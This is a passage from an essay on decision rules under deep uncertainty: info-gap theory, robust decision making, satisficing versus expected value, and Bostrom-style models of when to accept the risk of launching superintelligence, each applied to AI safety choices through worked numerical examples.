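This use of opportuneness goes beyond its intended role in the theory. Ben-Haim designed it for windfalls, which are usually outcomes far better than the critical requirement, and in the 2001 paper he treats it as a secondary tool for fine-tuning a choice. The 2012 article on risk analysis also suggests using it to break ties between options with similar robustness. That suggestion applies here because both options have zero robustness. But breaking a tie this way is a safe refinement when both plans can tolerate large errors. Here neither can tolerate any, so the whole decision depends on the tie-breaker.

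Even by this measure, the bold plan isn't necessarily better when the cautious plan has zero robustness. If the requirement were 71, the cautious plan would miss it but still be more opportune, with a score of 0.2 against 0.44 for the bold plan. The bold plan is more opportune only when the requirement is above 72.5. Someone who argues for a desperate bet therefore needs to show that the cautious plan will miss the requirement by a wide enough margin, not just that the best guess for it falls slightly short.

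Opportuneness also doesn't measure how badly a plan can fail. Suppose that missing 80 is bad but scoring below 40 would be a catastrophe. Against a requirement of 40, the cautious plan has a robustness of 6 and the bold plan 0.8. An error just large enough to lift the bold plan to 80 would drop it to 40 if it went the other way. Planners might then consider a mixed plan. One with an estimate of 67 and an error scale of 12 would have an opportuneness of about 1.1 for reaching 80 and a robustness of 2.25 for staying above 40. It would be less opportune than the bold plan but nearly three times as robust against catastrophe.

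They might also reconsider the 80. Ben-Haim expects people to go back and forth between setting the requirement and choosing an option, because they can see how much robustness each option loses as the requirement rises. If 60 is enough, the cautious plan has a robustness of 2 and the bold plan still has none. A patient who needs a cure can't lower the requirement, and perhaps humanity can't either. But the case for the gamble depends on the requirement at least as much as on either estimate.

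One commenter on Ben-Haim's blog post complained that the method seemed remarkably averse to risk. Ben-Haim replied that a risk-loving decision maker could accept low robustness while aiming at an ambitious outcome. That reply applies to the innovation at a requirement of 75, which has some robustness, but not to the desperate bet, which has none. Anyone who takes the desperate bet therefore needs another reason to believe in it.

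### When robustness tracks the odds

The obvious reason to choose the more robust option would be a better chance of success. Robustness is defined without probabilities, but Ben-Haim has proved several *proxy theorems*, which give conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. Where those conditions hold, someone can choose the option most likely to succeed without knowing its probability of success. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim (2011) offers this as a possible explanation of why foraging animals so often seem to settle for enough food. He also notes that more robustness does not always mean a better chance of success, and cites a proof by Lior Davidovitch that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions.

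One such condition is that the options' errors have the same shape once the analyst has adjusted for their different centres and spreads. Bell curves satisfy it, and so do uniform distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely. The chance of success is then

P = 1 − G((requirement − estimate) / error scale)

where G(x) is the probability that the adjusted error is below x. When the estimate meets the requirement, the fraction inside G is just the robustness with a minus sign, so higher robustness means a higher P. For bell curves, with the error scale as the standard deviation, this is the formula for reaching a pass mark that favoured underdogs' long shots. At a requirement of 60, the familiar option succeeds 98% of the time and the innovation 93%. At 65 the order reverses, with 84% for the familiar option and 89% for the innovation.

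The theorem covers only options with positive robustness, but the same formula also works for the desperate bet, where the requirement is above the estimate. The fraction inside G is then the opportuneness, so a lower opportuneness means a better chance of meeting the requirement. With bell curves, the cautious plan has a 2% chance of reaching 80 and the bold plan has a 21% chance. This is a stronger argument for the gamble than opportuneness alone provides.

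It assumes that both plans' errors have the same shape, which is hard to defend when one plan is gradual and the other is all-or-nothing. If the bold plan's extra spread were all on the low side, its opportuneness could still be 0.8 even though the plan never reached 80.

The analyst must also get the centre and spread right for each option. Ben-Haim (2008) states this explicitly in *Info-Gap Economics* and adds that the result usually fails for two-sided targets. For example, a central bank may want to stop the economy from running too hot or too cold. Any policy that moves the economy away from one limit moves it closer to the other, so a change that increases the smaller of the two safety margins can still reduce the chance of staying within both limits.

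### One unknown that affects every option

Another proxy theorem requires no assumption about the shape of the probability distribution. Suppose every option's result depends on the same unknown quantity and improves as that quantity rises. Each option then succeeds whenever the quantity is above some cut-off. If the analyst measures errors in that quantity on a single scale, the option with the lower cut-off is more robust. It succeeds in every case where the other option would, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are.

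The lecture notes state a broader version of the theorem, for a single unknown and any rule linking it to results, but this version does not always hold. Suppose the best estimate of the unknown is 0, one plan succeeds if the true value is at most 1, and the other succeeds if it is at least −1. Both plans have the same robustness, so the broader version implies they have the same chance of success. But if the true value is almost certainly 5, the first plan will almost certainly fail and the second will almost certainly succeed.

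This matters for AI because the difficulty of alignment can hurt one plan and help another. Gradual testing works best if alignment is easy, while an enforced halt might be easier to negotiate if alignment is hard and early failures make the danger plain to everyone. Comparing the robustness of these two plans would then be a poor guide to which is more likely to succeed.

Ben-Haim's extreme case, in which the status quo is certain to fail, can be settled without a theorem. The formulas represent that certainty as an error scale of zero. If a cautious plan will score exactly 70 and success requires 71, the plan can't succeed, so even a reckless alternative has at least as good a chance.

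But if the cautious plan's error scale is restored to 5 and its errors follow a bell curve, it reaches 71 about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the bold plan. The cautious plan's robustness is zero with or without that error scale. Arguments for desperate bets often shift from "our best guess is that caution will fall short" to "caution is certain to fail," and the robustness score is zero under both claims.

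### Is it a new method?

Sniedovich began a campaign in late 2006 to stop the spread of info-gap theory in Australia, where ecologists in particular had adopted it. He calls it a "voodoo decision theory." Part of the dispute is whether the theory is new. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is best. Ben-Haim presents info-gap theory as a different approach, and Sniedovich replies that its robustness calculation is maximin in disguise.

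The proof in the *Frequently Asked Questions* treats an option and a horizon h together as a single decision. The payoff is h if the result meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The worst payoff is therefore h if every result within the horizon meets the requirement, and 0 otherwise. Choosing the pair with the best worst payoff means choosing the option that meets the requirement over the widest horizon, which is the most robust one. Sniedovich adds that engineers and mathematicians have used the same measure since about 1960, calling it the *radius of stability*.

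Ben-Haim replies that maximin and info-gap theory need different information and can lead to different choices. Maximin needs a known worst case, while info-gap theory needs a requirement. In the earlier example, if everyone agrees that errors can't exceed two error scales, the worst result is 60 for the familiar option and 50 for the innovation, so the familiar option is the maximin choice. But if the requirement is 75, the innovation is the more robust choice.

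Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right about the mathematics. Sniedovich applies maximin to an artificial payoff made from the horizon of uncertainty and the performance requirement, and his proof that info-gap is a form of maximin works. Ben-Haim applies maximin directly to the results, as most people would, and its choices do differ from info-gap's. Sniedovich has the stronger argument about originality, but that matters little to someone choosing a plan, because an old method can still be a good one.

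### A poor guess at the centre

The more damaging objection is that info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, yet it relies on a best estimate that may then be little better than a guess. Every calculation starts from that estimate and works outwards until it reaches the first case in which the option fails. Anything further out has no effect on the result. Sniedovich calls this ignored region "No Man's Land" and compares the method to hunting for treasure around downtown Melbourne because of a rumour, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia.

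Info-gap theory can rank a plan that fails almost everywhere above one that succeeds almost everywhere. Suppose the best estimate of some unknown is 0, but its true value could be anywhere between −100 and 100. Plan X fails only if the value is between 1 and 1.1, while Plan Y succeeds only if it is between −2 and 2. X has a robustness of 1 and Y has a robustness of 2, so Y ranks higher. Changing the estimate can also change the ranking. Sniedovich (2010), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, finds that one decision is very robust with the first of three possible estimates, fragile with the second and not robust at all with the third.

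Ben-Haim answered in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* as Sniedovich's *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012). He writes that small robustness warrants confidence only near the estimate, while large robustness warrants it over a wide range. Whether robustness is large is a judgment for the analyst, like many others in risk analysis.

That answer is fair when success depends on being on the right side of a single cut-off, because there can then be no separate region of failure or success further from the estimate. If the options also share one unknown, their ranking doesn't depend on where the estimate is. The answer is weaker for plans like X and Y. It also relies on judgments of likelihood, which the theory was supposed to do without. Calling a robustness of 2 "large" means believing that errors bigger than two error scales are unlikely. The ecologist Keith Hayes and three colleagues made a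 similar complaint in a 2013 article, which Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013). They found that users of the theory were bringing in plausibility "in an ad hoc manner," and asked them to explain why the method should give useful answers in their case.

The error scales need the same scrutiny as the estimates. At a requirement of 65, the innovation has a robustness of 1.25, compared with 1 for the familiar option. Lowering the innovation's estimate from 90 to 80 would reduce its robustness to 0.75, and raising its error scale from 20 to 30 would reduce it to 0.83. Either change alone would reverse the choice. An engineer can check numbers like these by drilling a few hundred holes and measuring them, but nobody can do that for an untested plan to make superintelligence safe. People who disagree about the plan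 will probably disagree about its error scale too.

For AI, the method is more useful for examining an argument than for settling it. Planners can ask anyone who proposes a bet to name the requirement, say how far they expect caution to fall short of it, and explain how wrong each estimate could be. If small changes in the starting guess change the answer, planners would do better to test each option across many different futures than to work outwards from a single guess.

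## Robust decision making and the dispute between satisficing and expected value

Robust Decision Making, or RDM, is a way of testing plans against many futures when nobody can agree which future is likely. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000. Traditional scenario planners wrote two or three stories about the future and planned for each, whereas RDM analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or thousands of futures, then look for the ones in which a plan fails.

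In robust decision making, analysts first build a model that links policies to results. They list the strategies worth comparing and give each uncertain number in the model a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. Then they test the strategies under many combinations of those values. For each combination, they record a strategy's *regret*, the difference between its result and that of the best strategy for that combination. If the best strategy scores 80 and another scores 65, the second has a regret of 15. The analysts then look for the conditions under which each strategy does badly, revise the strategies to cope with those conditions, and test them again.

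The model only has to show what would follow from a given set of assumptions, not predict the future.

### Taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

In an early application of this approach, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission energy technology, or both. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone unless some market failure stops useful technologies from spreading.

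Their model simulated producers who choose among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies, such as coal, gas and renewables. The producers differ in what they want from a technology and how much risk they tolerate. They learn about a new technology partly from others who have tried it, and its price may fall as more of them adopt it. The policies also adjust. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but returns to $100 if the world economy shrinks. The subsidy ends permanently once low-emission technologies have half the market, or if they still have less than a fifth of it after 15 years.

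The model had more than 40 parameters, and for many of them the evidence allowed a wide range of values. A computer search found 1,611 combinations of values that roughly reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995 and did not let a new technology go from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years. Yet the emissions these combinations projected for the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons a year to over 30 billion.

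Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 futures to find the parameters that most affected the spread of low-emission technology. The four they found were how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from one another, how much their preferences differ, and how strongly they dislike risk. They added a fifth for the damage from climate change. They then compared the strategies on a grid of values for these five parameters, rather than in all 1,611 futures, and held everything else at its average. They measured success by the value of economic output from 1995 to 2045.

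The tax alone did best when costs barely fell with use, producers hardly learned from each other and their preferences differed little. When these effects were larger, the combination of tax and subsidy did best. The subsidy alone was never a viable response. Policymakers needed to see only about a one in three chance that the market failures were important to prefer the combination.

The two researchers then challenged their own conclusion with a second search, checking about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases in which the tax alone was better. They found that it was better in futures with no learning, futures with little learning and identical preferences, and futures in which energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to tell which strategy was ahead.

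The winning strategy was a hedge that combined a tax with a subsidy that ends automatically. A government can run both at once, but nobody can both halt AI development and race to finish first. An AI version of the study would also have much less history to test its assumptions against. Robalino and Lempert could discard any set of assumptions that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995, and they still thought their model of how producers learn from each other was almost certainly poor.

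Some of the approach carries over to AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty, and recommends early action that they can scale up and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. These recommendations are closer to the self-adjusting tax than to a single large bet.

### Three rules, two plans

Once the computer has finished, someone still has to choose a plan. For example, a bet on an untested idea for aligning AI might score 100 if the idea works and 10, a catastrophe, if it fails. A cautious plan that doesn't use the idea might score a disappointing 45 either way.

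| | Idea works | Idea fails | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value if the idea has a 30% chance | Expected value if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| Bet | 100 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 37 | 55 |
| Rule's choice | | | Cautious plan | Bet | Cautious plan | Bet |

Maximin, which picks the plan with the best worst result, favours caution. *Minimax regret* picks the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the alternative. It favours the bet, because caution could turn out to be 55 points worse than the bet, while the bet could be at most 35 points worse than caution. Expected value favours the bet if the idea has more than a 39% chance of working.

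Minimax regret doesn't require a probability, but with only two plans and two futures, it always favors the same plan as expected value does when the futures are equally likely. Someone who uses it in that case because they can't justify any probability therefore acts as if they had assigned each future 50%.

### The case for robust satisficing

Several of RDM's developers recommend a different rule, *robust satisficing*, under which planners choose the option that gives a satisfactory result over the widest range of futures. They can also apply the rule to probabilities, by choosing the plan whose expected result is good enough over the widest range of probabilities that the evidence allows.

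*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022), examines the argument for robust satisficing. Suppose the best guess is that the alignment idea has a 50% chance of working, but the evidence allows anything from 10% to 60%. At 50%, the bet has the higher expected value, but at 10% it has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. It seems unwise to stake everything on one guess when others that fit the evidence just as well make the same plan look terrible.

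If an expected score of 40 is good enough, the cautious plan meets that standard at every probability in the range. The bet meets it only if the idea has at least a one-in-three chance of working, which is true in about half of the range. The cautious plan is therefore the better choice under robust satisficing.

Other rules can handle a range of probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad think they weigh those probabilities in the wrong way. They borrow the image of a committee in which each member evaluates the plans using a different admissible probability. Judging each plan by its lowest expected value takes into account only the member most pessimistic about that plan. If a plan is permissible whenever any member thinks it best, both plans are allowed here, and if the members must be unanimous, neither is. Under robust satisficing, the choice depends on how much of the committee finds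 each plan acceptable.

As with info-gap robustness, a higher requirement can reverse the choice. If the required score rises from 40 to 50, the cautious plan fails at every probability in the range. The bet passes when the idea has at least a 44% chance, which covers a bit under a third of the range, so robust satisficing now favors the bet, even though it fails over most of the range and is very likely to be catastrophic at the bottom. The rule ignores how badly a plan fails, so an argument that began as a warning against gambling on one guess can end up supporting the gamble.

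### Does counting futures assume probabilities?

"About half of the range" depends on how the range is measured. Suppose a safety plan needs five years, and superintelligence could arrive in anything from one year to 20. If analysts space the possible futures evenly by arrival date, the plan has enough time in 79% of them. If they space futures over the same range evenly by speed of progress, so that arriving in one year is twice as fast as arriving in two, the plan has enough time in only 16%.

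Robalino and Lempert faced a version of this problem. They mapped which probabilities would favour each policy, so that readers could apply their own. They ranked economies on a six-level scale by how far they departed from the textbook case. Readers could choose the probability of the level at one end, but the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other five.

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that earlier decision rules related to robust satisficing also use equal weighting. RDM's developers describe robust satisficing as inspired by a rule that the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, which gives every possible set of probabilities the same weight. In an influential 1972 paper on robustness, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged that their measure was equivalent to treating all futures as equally likely and scoring each as 1 or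 0. This is awkward for people who turned to robustness because they thought nobody could justify such probabilities.

Assigning probabilities to the probabilities doesn't help, because they can then be averaged into a single probability, as the statistician Leonard Savage observed. If every figure from 10% to 60% is equally likely to be right, the idea's overall chance is 35%. The bet's expected score is then 41.5, so ordinary expected value favors caution without any new rule.

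Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on the satisficers' behalf. Savage's argument assumes that one of the figures is correct and that the problem is to find out which. Some philosophers deny this and say that when the evidence is poor, the right state of mind is itself imprecise, so "somewhere from 10% to 60%" is a complete answer. If they are right, a measure of how much of that range supports a plan would not be a probability, because the range isn't a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

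Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade. RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as "unknown," which suggests that there are correct ones to know. The reply also works only for ranges of probabilities. Most RDM studies count futures instead, and because exactly one future will happen, Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much harder to defend these studies against the charge that they covertly assume probabilities.

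The objection damages robust satisficing as a rule more than it damages RDM as a practice. It is useful to know that a plan fails whenever AI progress is fast, however the analyst spaces the futures, but knowing that it succeeds in 79% of them is useful only if somebody will defend the spacing.

### Good enough when better is available

Simon's homeowner could settle for an acceptable price because offers might arrive one at a time, but RDM compares plans side by side. If the requirement is 40 and a second cautious plan scores 50 whether or not the alignment idea works, a pure satisficer could still knowingly pick the one that scores 45, which is worse in every future. Some philosophers accept such choices. Michael Slote, for example, argued that an agent may sometimes choose a satisfactory outcome over a better one that requires no extra sacrifice.

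Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a less drastic solution, in which robust satisficing can be a test that plans must pass without settling the choice. Planners would keep the plans that do equally well on the test, discard any that another plan beats in every scenario, and choose among the rest on other grounds. This fixes the problem, but those other grounds could easily be expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to elections to explain why one might set a pass mark for plans instead of choosing the plan that is best over the widest range. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone splits the mix into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30% of the vote, and the tax alone wins. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, can avoid this because most supporters of one mix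 would approve of the other.

The same thing can happen when analysts count the futures in which each plan is best. A proposal to halt AI development could lose just because analysts listed it as five proposals with different enforcement rules. Giving every plan the same fixed pass mark prevents this.

Regret offers no such protection, since a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose the earlier table had a third plan that scores 20 if the alignment idea works and 75 if it fails. The bet's largest regret would rise from 35 to 65, while the cautious plan's would stay at 55. Under minimax regret, the cautious plan would then rank above the bet, even though nobody would choose the new plan, whose largest regret is 80.

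For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad reject the usual RDM practice of calling a plan satisfactory when its regret is small. RDM's developers defend the practice by saying that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. But low regret can also hide a disaster. If no policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. Similarly, if every available plan for superintelligence ended in extinction, an analyst who looked only at regret would call them all satisfactory.

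Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method might be better than approval voting and need no pass mark. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing by analogy with elections.

### Little evidence that it works

Good results could justify trusting a decision rule even if its theory were weak, but RDM has few results so far because its users apply it to policies whose effects will take decades to appear. Existing evaluations mostly concern how people use and perceive the tools, not whether the decisions turned out well.

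Mogensen and Thorstad consider two replies. The first is that traditional forecasting methods have often failed under deep uncertainty, which is a reason to want a different method but not to choose RDM over its many rivals. The second is that psychological research on human judgment suggests that methods like RDM should work. They answer that there is generally little evidence about which procedures succeed over very long periods, and that the uncertainty would not be so deep if there were more. They conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about good choice, though they allow that someone might find indirect evidence.

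The same complaint applies to expected value with guessed probabilities, which has no better record on questions like these. Even a success would be hard to interpret, because one case can't show whether the method was good or its users were lucky. For example, solar power has become much cheaper as its use has grown, which fits the conditions under which Robalino and Lempert favoured adding a subsidy.

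### Sticking with the best guess

Defenders of expected value acknowledge that the probabilities are uncertain. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, concedes that the evidence doesn't settle them, but he still advises us to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded," and to do our best with the numbers.

This argument has considerable merit, because readers can criticize a stated guess of 35% but may not notice one built into the spacing of a grid. Expected value can also lead to very cautious choices if the score for a catastrophe is low enough. In the example, lowering the score for failure from 10 to −100 would make the bet unattractive unless the idea had at least a 73% chance of working.

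A person deciding alone can follow Broome's advice and use their own best guess about the odds, but governments negotiating over AI may have very different best guesses, and none has a reason to adopt another's. They may still agree on a plan. Robalino and Lempert looked for robust strategies partly because they thought such strategies might be the only politically viable ones when the people affected disagree so much. This is a good argument for RDM even if robust satisficing is wrong as a theory of rational choice.

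Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a book on existential risk, defended expected value in a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He was discussing people who avoid long projects because powerful AI might arrive first and make the work pointless. A book, he said, takes about five years to have an effect, and the author would feel awful if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was still typesetting it. But Ord thinks it is a mistake to decide on that basis, or to ask, "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a 50% cut in a project's expected value is small compared with the differences in expected value between projects.

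Ord uses "regret" to mean a feeling that people anticipate, while RDM uses it for a calculated quantity, and the two can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a short project is worth 1 whatever happens, while a book is worth 10 if AI takes more than five years to arrive and nothing if it arrives sooner. With even odds, the book's expected value is 5. Its largest regret is 1, because if AI arrives early, the author loses only the value of the short project. The short project's largest regret is 9, so the book is also the better choice under minimax regret. People make the mistake Ord describes when they imagine the pain of wasted work but forget what they would miss out on by never trying.

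Wiblin also put to Ord an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated in less than five years. Greenblatt thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival, partly because fewer people are working on it and partly because planning is easier for a world that still resembles the present. Ord accepted most of this and admitted that his calculation had focused too much on the risk of being overtaken. He still thought the advice was wrong for some people, such as someone with a good chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035.

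Ord's argument supports bets where failure means only that the people involved have lost some years. His examples are books, careers and research programmes, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's attempt to find a different, safer approach to building AI. The argument gives much less support to a company whose failed bet could kill people, and the expected value of that bet would have to include those deaths.

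### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Maximizing expected value can also go wrong by favoring a tiny chance of a huge gain over a guaranteed smaller one. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a gain worth a trillion has an expected value of 1,000, so it beats a guaranteed gain of 999. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such long shots *fanaticism*. It matters for AI because the future could contain an enormous number of people. Someone could defend a reckless plan by claiming it has a tiny chance of leading to an astronomically good future, and no evidence could show that the chance is exactly zero.

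The main reply is that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback. Most people would give up a prize for a 99% chance of one that is a thousand times better. Someone who keeps making such trades, cutting their remaining chance by 1% each time, will have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning anything after 1,375 trades. To avoid this, they must refuse one of the trades, although each looks worthwhile, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

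Capping the value of an outcome would block the last trades, but near the cap, saving billions more lives would add almost no value. Ignoring very small probabilities would also block them, but someone who ignores one-in-a-million risks could take a million of them and face a 63% chance of disaster.

Few arguments about AI safety depend on whether to accept fanaticism, which means letting tiny chances of enormous gains decide what to do. When people disagree about whether a bet has a 5% or a 30% chance, both chances are too large to raise the problem. And if survival scores 1 and extinction scores 0, no gain can be enormous, so a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of survival is worth a billionth of a point. The problem returns when some kinds of survival count as vastly better than others. Anyone whose case for a bet relies on such differences should say so, because their case would be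 much weaker if they counted only the chance of survival.

### Where the choice of rule matters

Satisficing and expected value lead to the same choice when an outcome either passes or fails and everyone accepts the same probabilities, but they can lead to different choices when success or failure comes in degrees. Suppose success means scoring at least 50. Caution scores 45, while a bet on the alignment idea has a 30% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 10. If every point counts, caution is better, with an expected score of 45 against 37 for the bet. The satisficer takes the bet, because only the bet can reach 50 and a 45 is as much a failure as a 10. If 45 means that humanity survives in a poorer and more dangerous world and 10 means extinction, treating them alike is very hard to defend.

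A satisficer can respond by adding a second requirement, for example that the chance of extinction stay below 20%. The bet then fails the new requirement and the cautious plan still fails the old one, so neither is satisfactory. The satisficer can only look for another plan or lower a standard. Expected value always ranks the options, which is an advantage when someone has to act. But it requires assigning a numerical value to extinction, and people who disagree about that value will disagree about the ranking.

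Disputed probabilities lead the two rules to different choices only some of the time. In the example, the two options have equal expected value when the alignment idea has a 39% chance of working. If one government puts the chance at 5% and another at 30%, their estimates differ sixfold, but both should reject the bet. If a third puts it at 50%, the disagreement affects the choice, and further tests of the idea would be most useful if they could show whether the chance is above or below 39%.

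## Models of when to accept the risk of building superintelligence

Testing an alignment idea before betting on it takes time, and the background risk continues in the meantime. Several researchers have modeled how long to wait by comparing the large, one-off risk of launching a superintelligence with the smaller risk humanity faces each year before the launch.

Let r(t) be the *launch risk*, the probability that a superintelligence launched in year t would wipe out humanity. Let m be the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, and suppose that a successful launch ends it. The chance of reaching safety by launching in year t is then

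S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − r(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until year t, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting shrinks the first factor and, if safety work is making progress, increases the second. S is greatest when these effects cancel out, which happens when

−r′(t) = m(1 − r(t))

The left side is the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk, and the right side is the rate at which background risk reduces the chance of success. Waiting is better as long as the left side is larger.

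Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting about 29 years gives the best chance of reaching safety, 96%, compared with 80% for launching at once. By then the launch risk is about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best wait is only about 8 years, when the launch risk is still about 9% and the chance of reaching safety is 84%.

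Underestimating the background risk can lead someone to wait when they would do better to launch at once. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% when it is really 1% would wait 29 years and have a 74% chance of reaching safety. Overestimating the risk can lead them to wait 8 years when 29 would be best, which lowers the chance from 96% to 91%.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, used an expert survey in an earlier model of this trade-off. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that coming from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the century, come to a little under 0.2% a year, which would make the best wait in this example a little over 20 years, though the survey recorded only opinions.

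### Why any gamble can beat waiting forever

The condition comes from a short model that Binder published in 2021. If the launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate k, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to m/(m + k). Faster safety progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk. If safety progress stops, k is zero and it is best to launch immediately, even if the launch risk is 99%.

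That result is another example of bold play. A constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity, so a 1% chance of success is better than none, and waiting only makes it less likely that humanity gets to try. The result assumes that only superintelligence can end the background risk. If better treaties and vaccines could limit the total background risk over all time to 10%, and the launch risk stayed at 20%, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if it never launched and an 80% chance if it did.

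Binder also noted that many actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war might face a 1% yearly risk of destruction while humanity faces 0.1%. It would be willing to launch a superintelligence at a risk of about 9%, although the best threshold for humanity is about 1%. Publishing a safety technique could even backfire if it made launching attractive to such a government while the risk was still too high for everyone else.

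*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers the simpler rule that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks. The rule leaves out the rate of safety progress. A launch risk of 50% is a good reason to wait if another year would lower it to 45%, but not if another year would leave it unchanged. The paper also mentions that war, or a build-up of unused computing power, could raise the risk from AI during a delay, in which case waiting would increase both the risk from AI and the other risks.

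### Counting the people who will die anyway

Bostrom's working paper has the same structure but estimates how many more years people now alive can expect to live, rather than humanity's chance of survival. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. This is why Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart bypass surgery rather than Russian roulette, which a player can simply refuse.

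The simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

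(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so the break-even risk is 97.1%. If a successful launch raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even falls to 33.3%. The high figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing.

When waiting can make the launch safer, the background risk is an average person's yearly chance of dying, 1/40 or 2.5%. This is 25 times the 0.1% extinction risk in the earlier example. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this higher background risk shortens the best wait from 29 years to 8 months.

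The delays that give the longest life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model are:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
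| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait makes sense when safety progress is very fast, because researchers finish most of the work in a year or two. It also makes sense when progress is very slow, because people die during the wait and gain little safety. Long delays are best only when the launch risk is very high and progress is slow but useful.

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is, which economists represent by discounting future years. A discount rate of 3% a year makes 1,400 years of life expectancy worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now then falls from 97% to 44%. With a launch risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the break-even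 risk rises to 72%, and launching at once is again the best policy for the same launch risk.

Bostrom's next version of the model assumes that people value a 1,400-year life less than 35 times as much as a 40-year one. It keeps the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 8 years, when the risk is still 21%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 4 years, when the risk is still 48%.

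### Reaching capability fast, then pausing

Safety progress may speed up once a superintelligence exists but before its developers deploy it, because researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work. In Bostrom's more detailed model, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that point, 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. At those rates, the first 1.3 years cut the launch risk roughly in half. The best pause is often exactly 1.3 years, because the model assumes the fast progress ends then.

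If developers could also choose when to reach that point, it would often be best to get there quickly and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose a system would normally be ten years away, with a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. The best policy is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, at which point launching carries a risk of about 26%. Taking the full ten years before the same pause would lower the risk to about 16%, but so many people would die in the meantime that life expectancy, after discounting and the other adjustments, would not increase.

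In another version of the model, developers start out unsure how dangerous the system is, test it as they go, and use the results to decide how long to pause. A system with a 20% chance of catastrophe still passes each test 80% of the time, so one pass proves little, but a run of failures is a strong warning. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones gives a better expected outcome than any fixed launch date, provided developers do wait when the results are bad.

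Bostrom doesn't claim that the paper settles what anyone should do. Nobody controls the timing of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could push development into less careful countries or become a permanent ban. The paper also leaves out the interests of future generations. He had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise extinction risk, but left this for later work that he says might never get done.

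### What the surgery analogy leaves out

Calculations of how long existing people will live have been criticized most for treating human extinction the same way as a patient's death in surgery. If a bypass patient dies, their children and their country carry on, but if a launch of superintelligence failed, nobody would be left.

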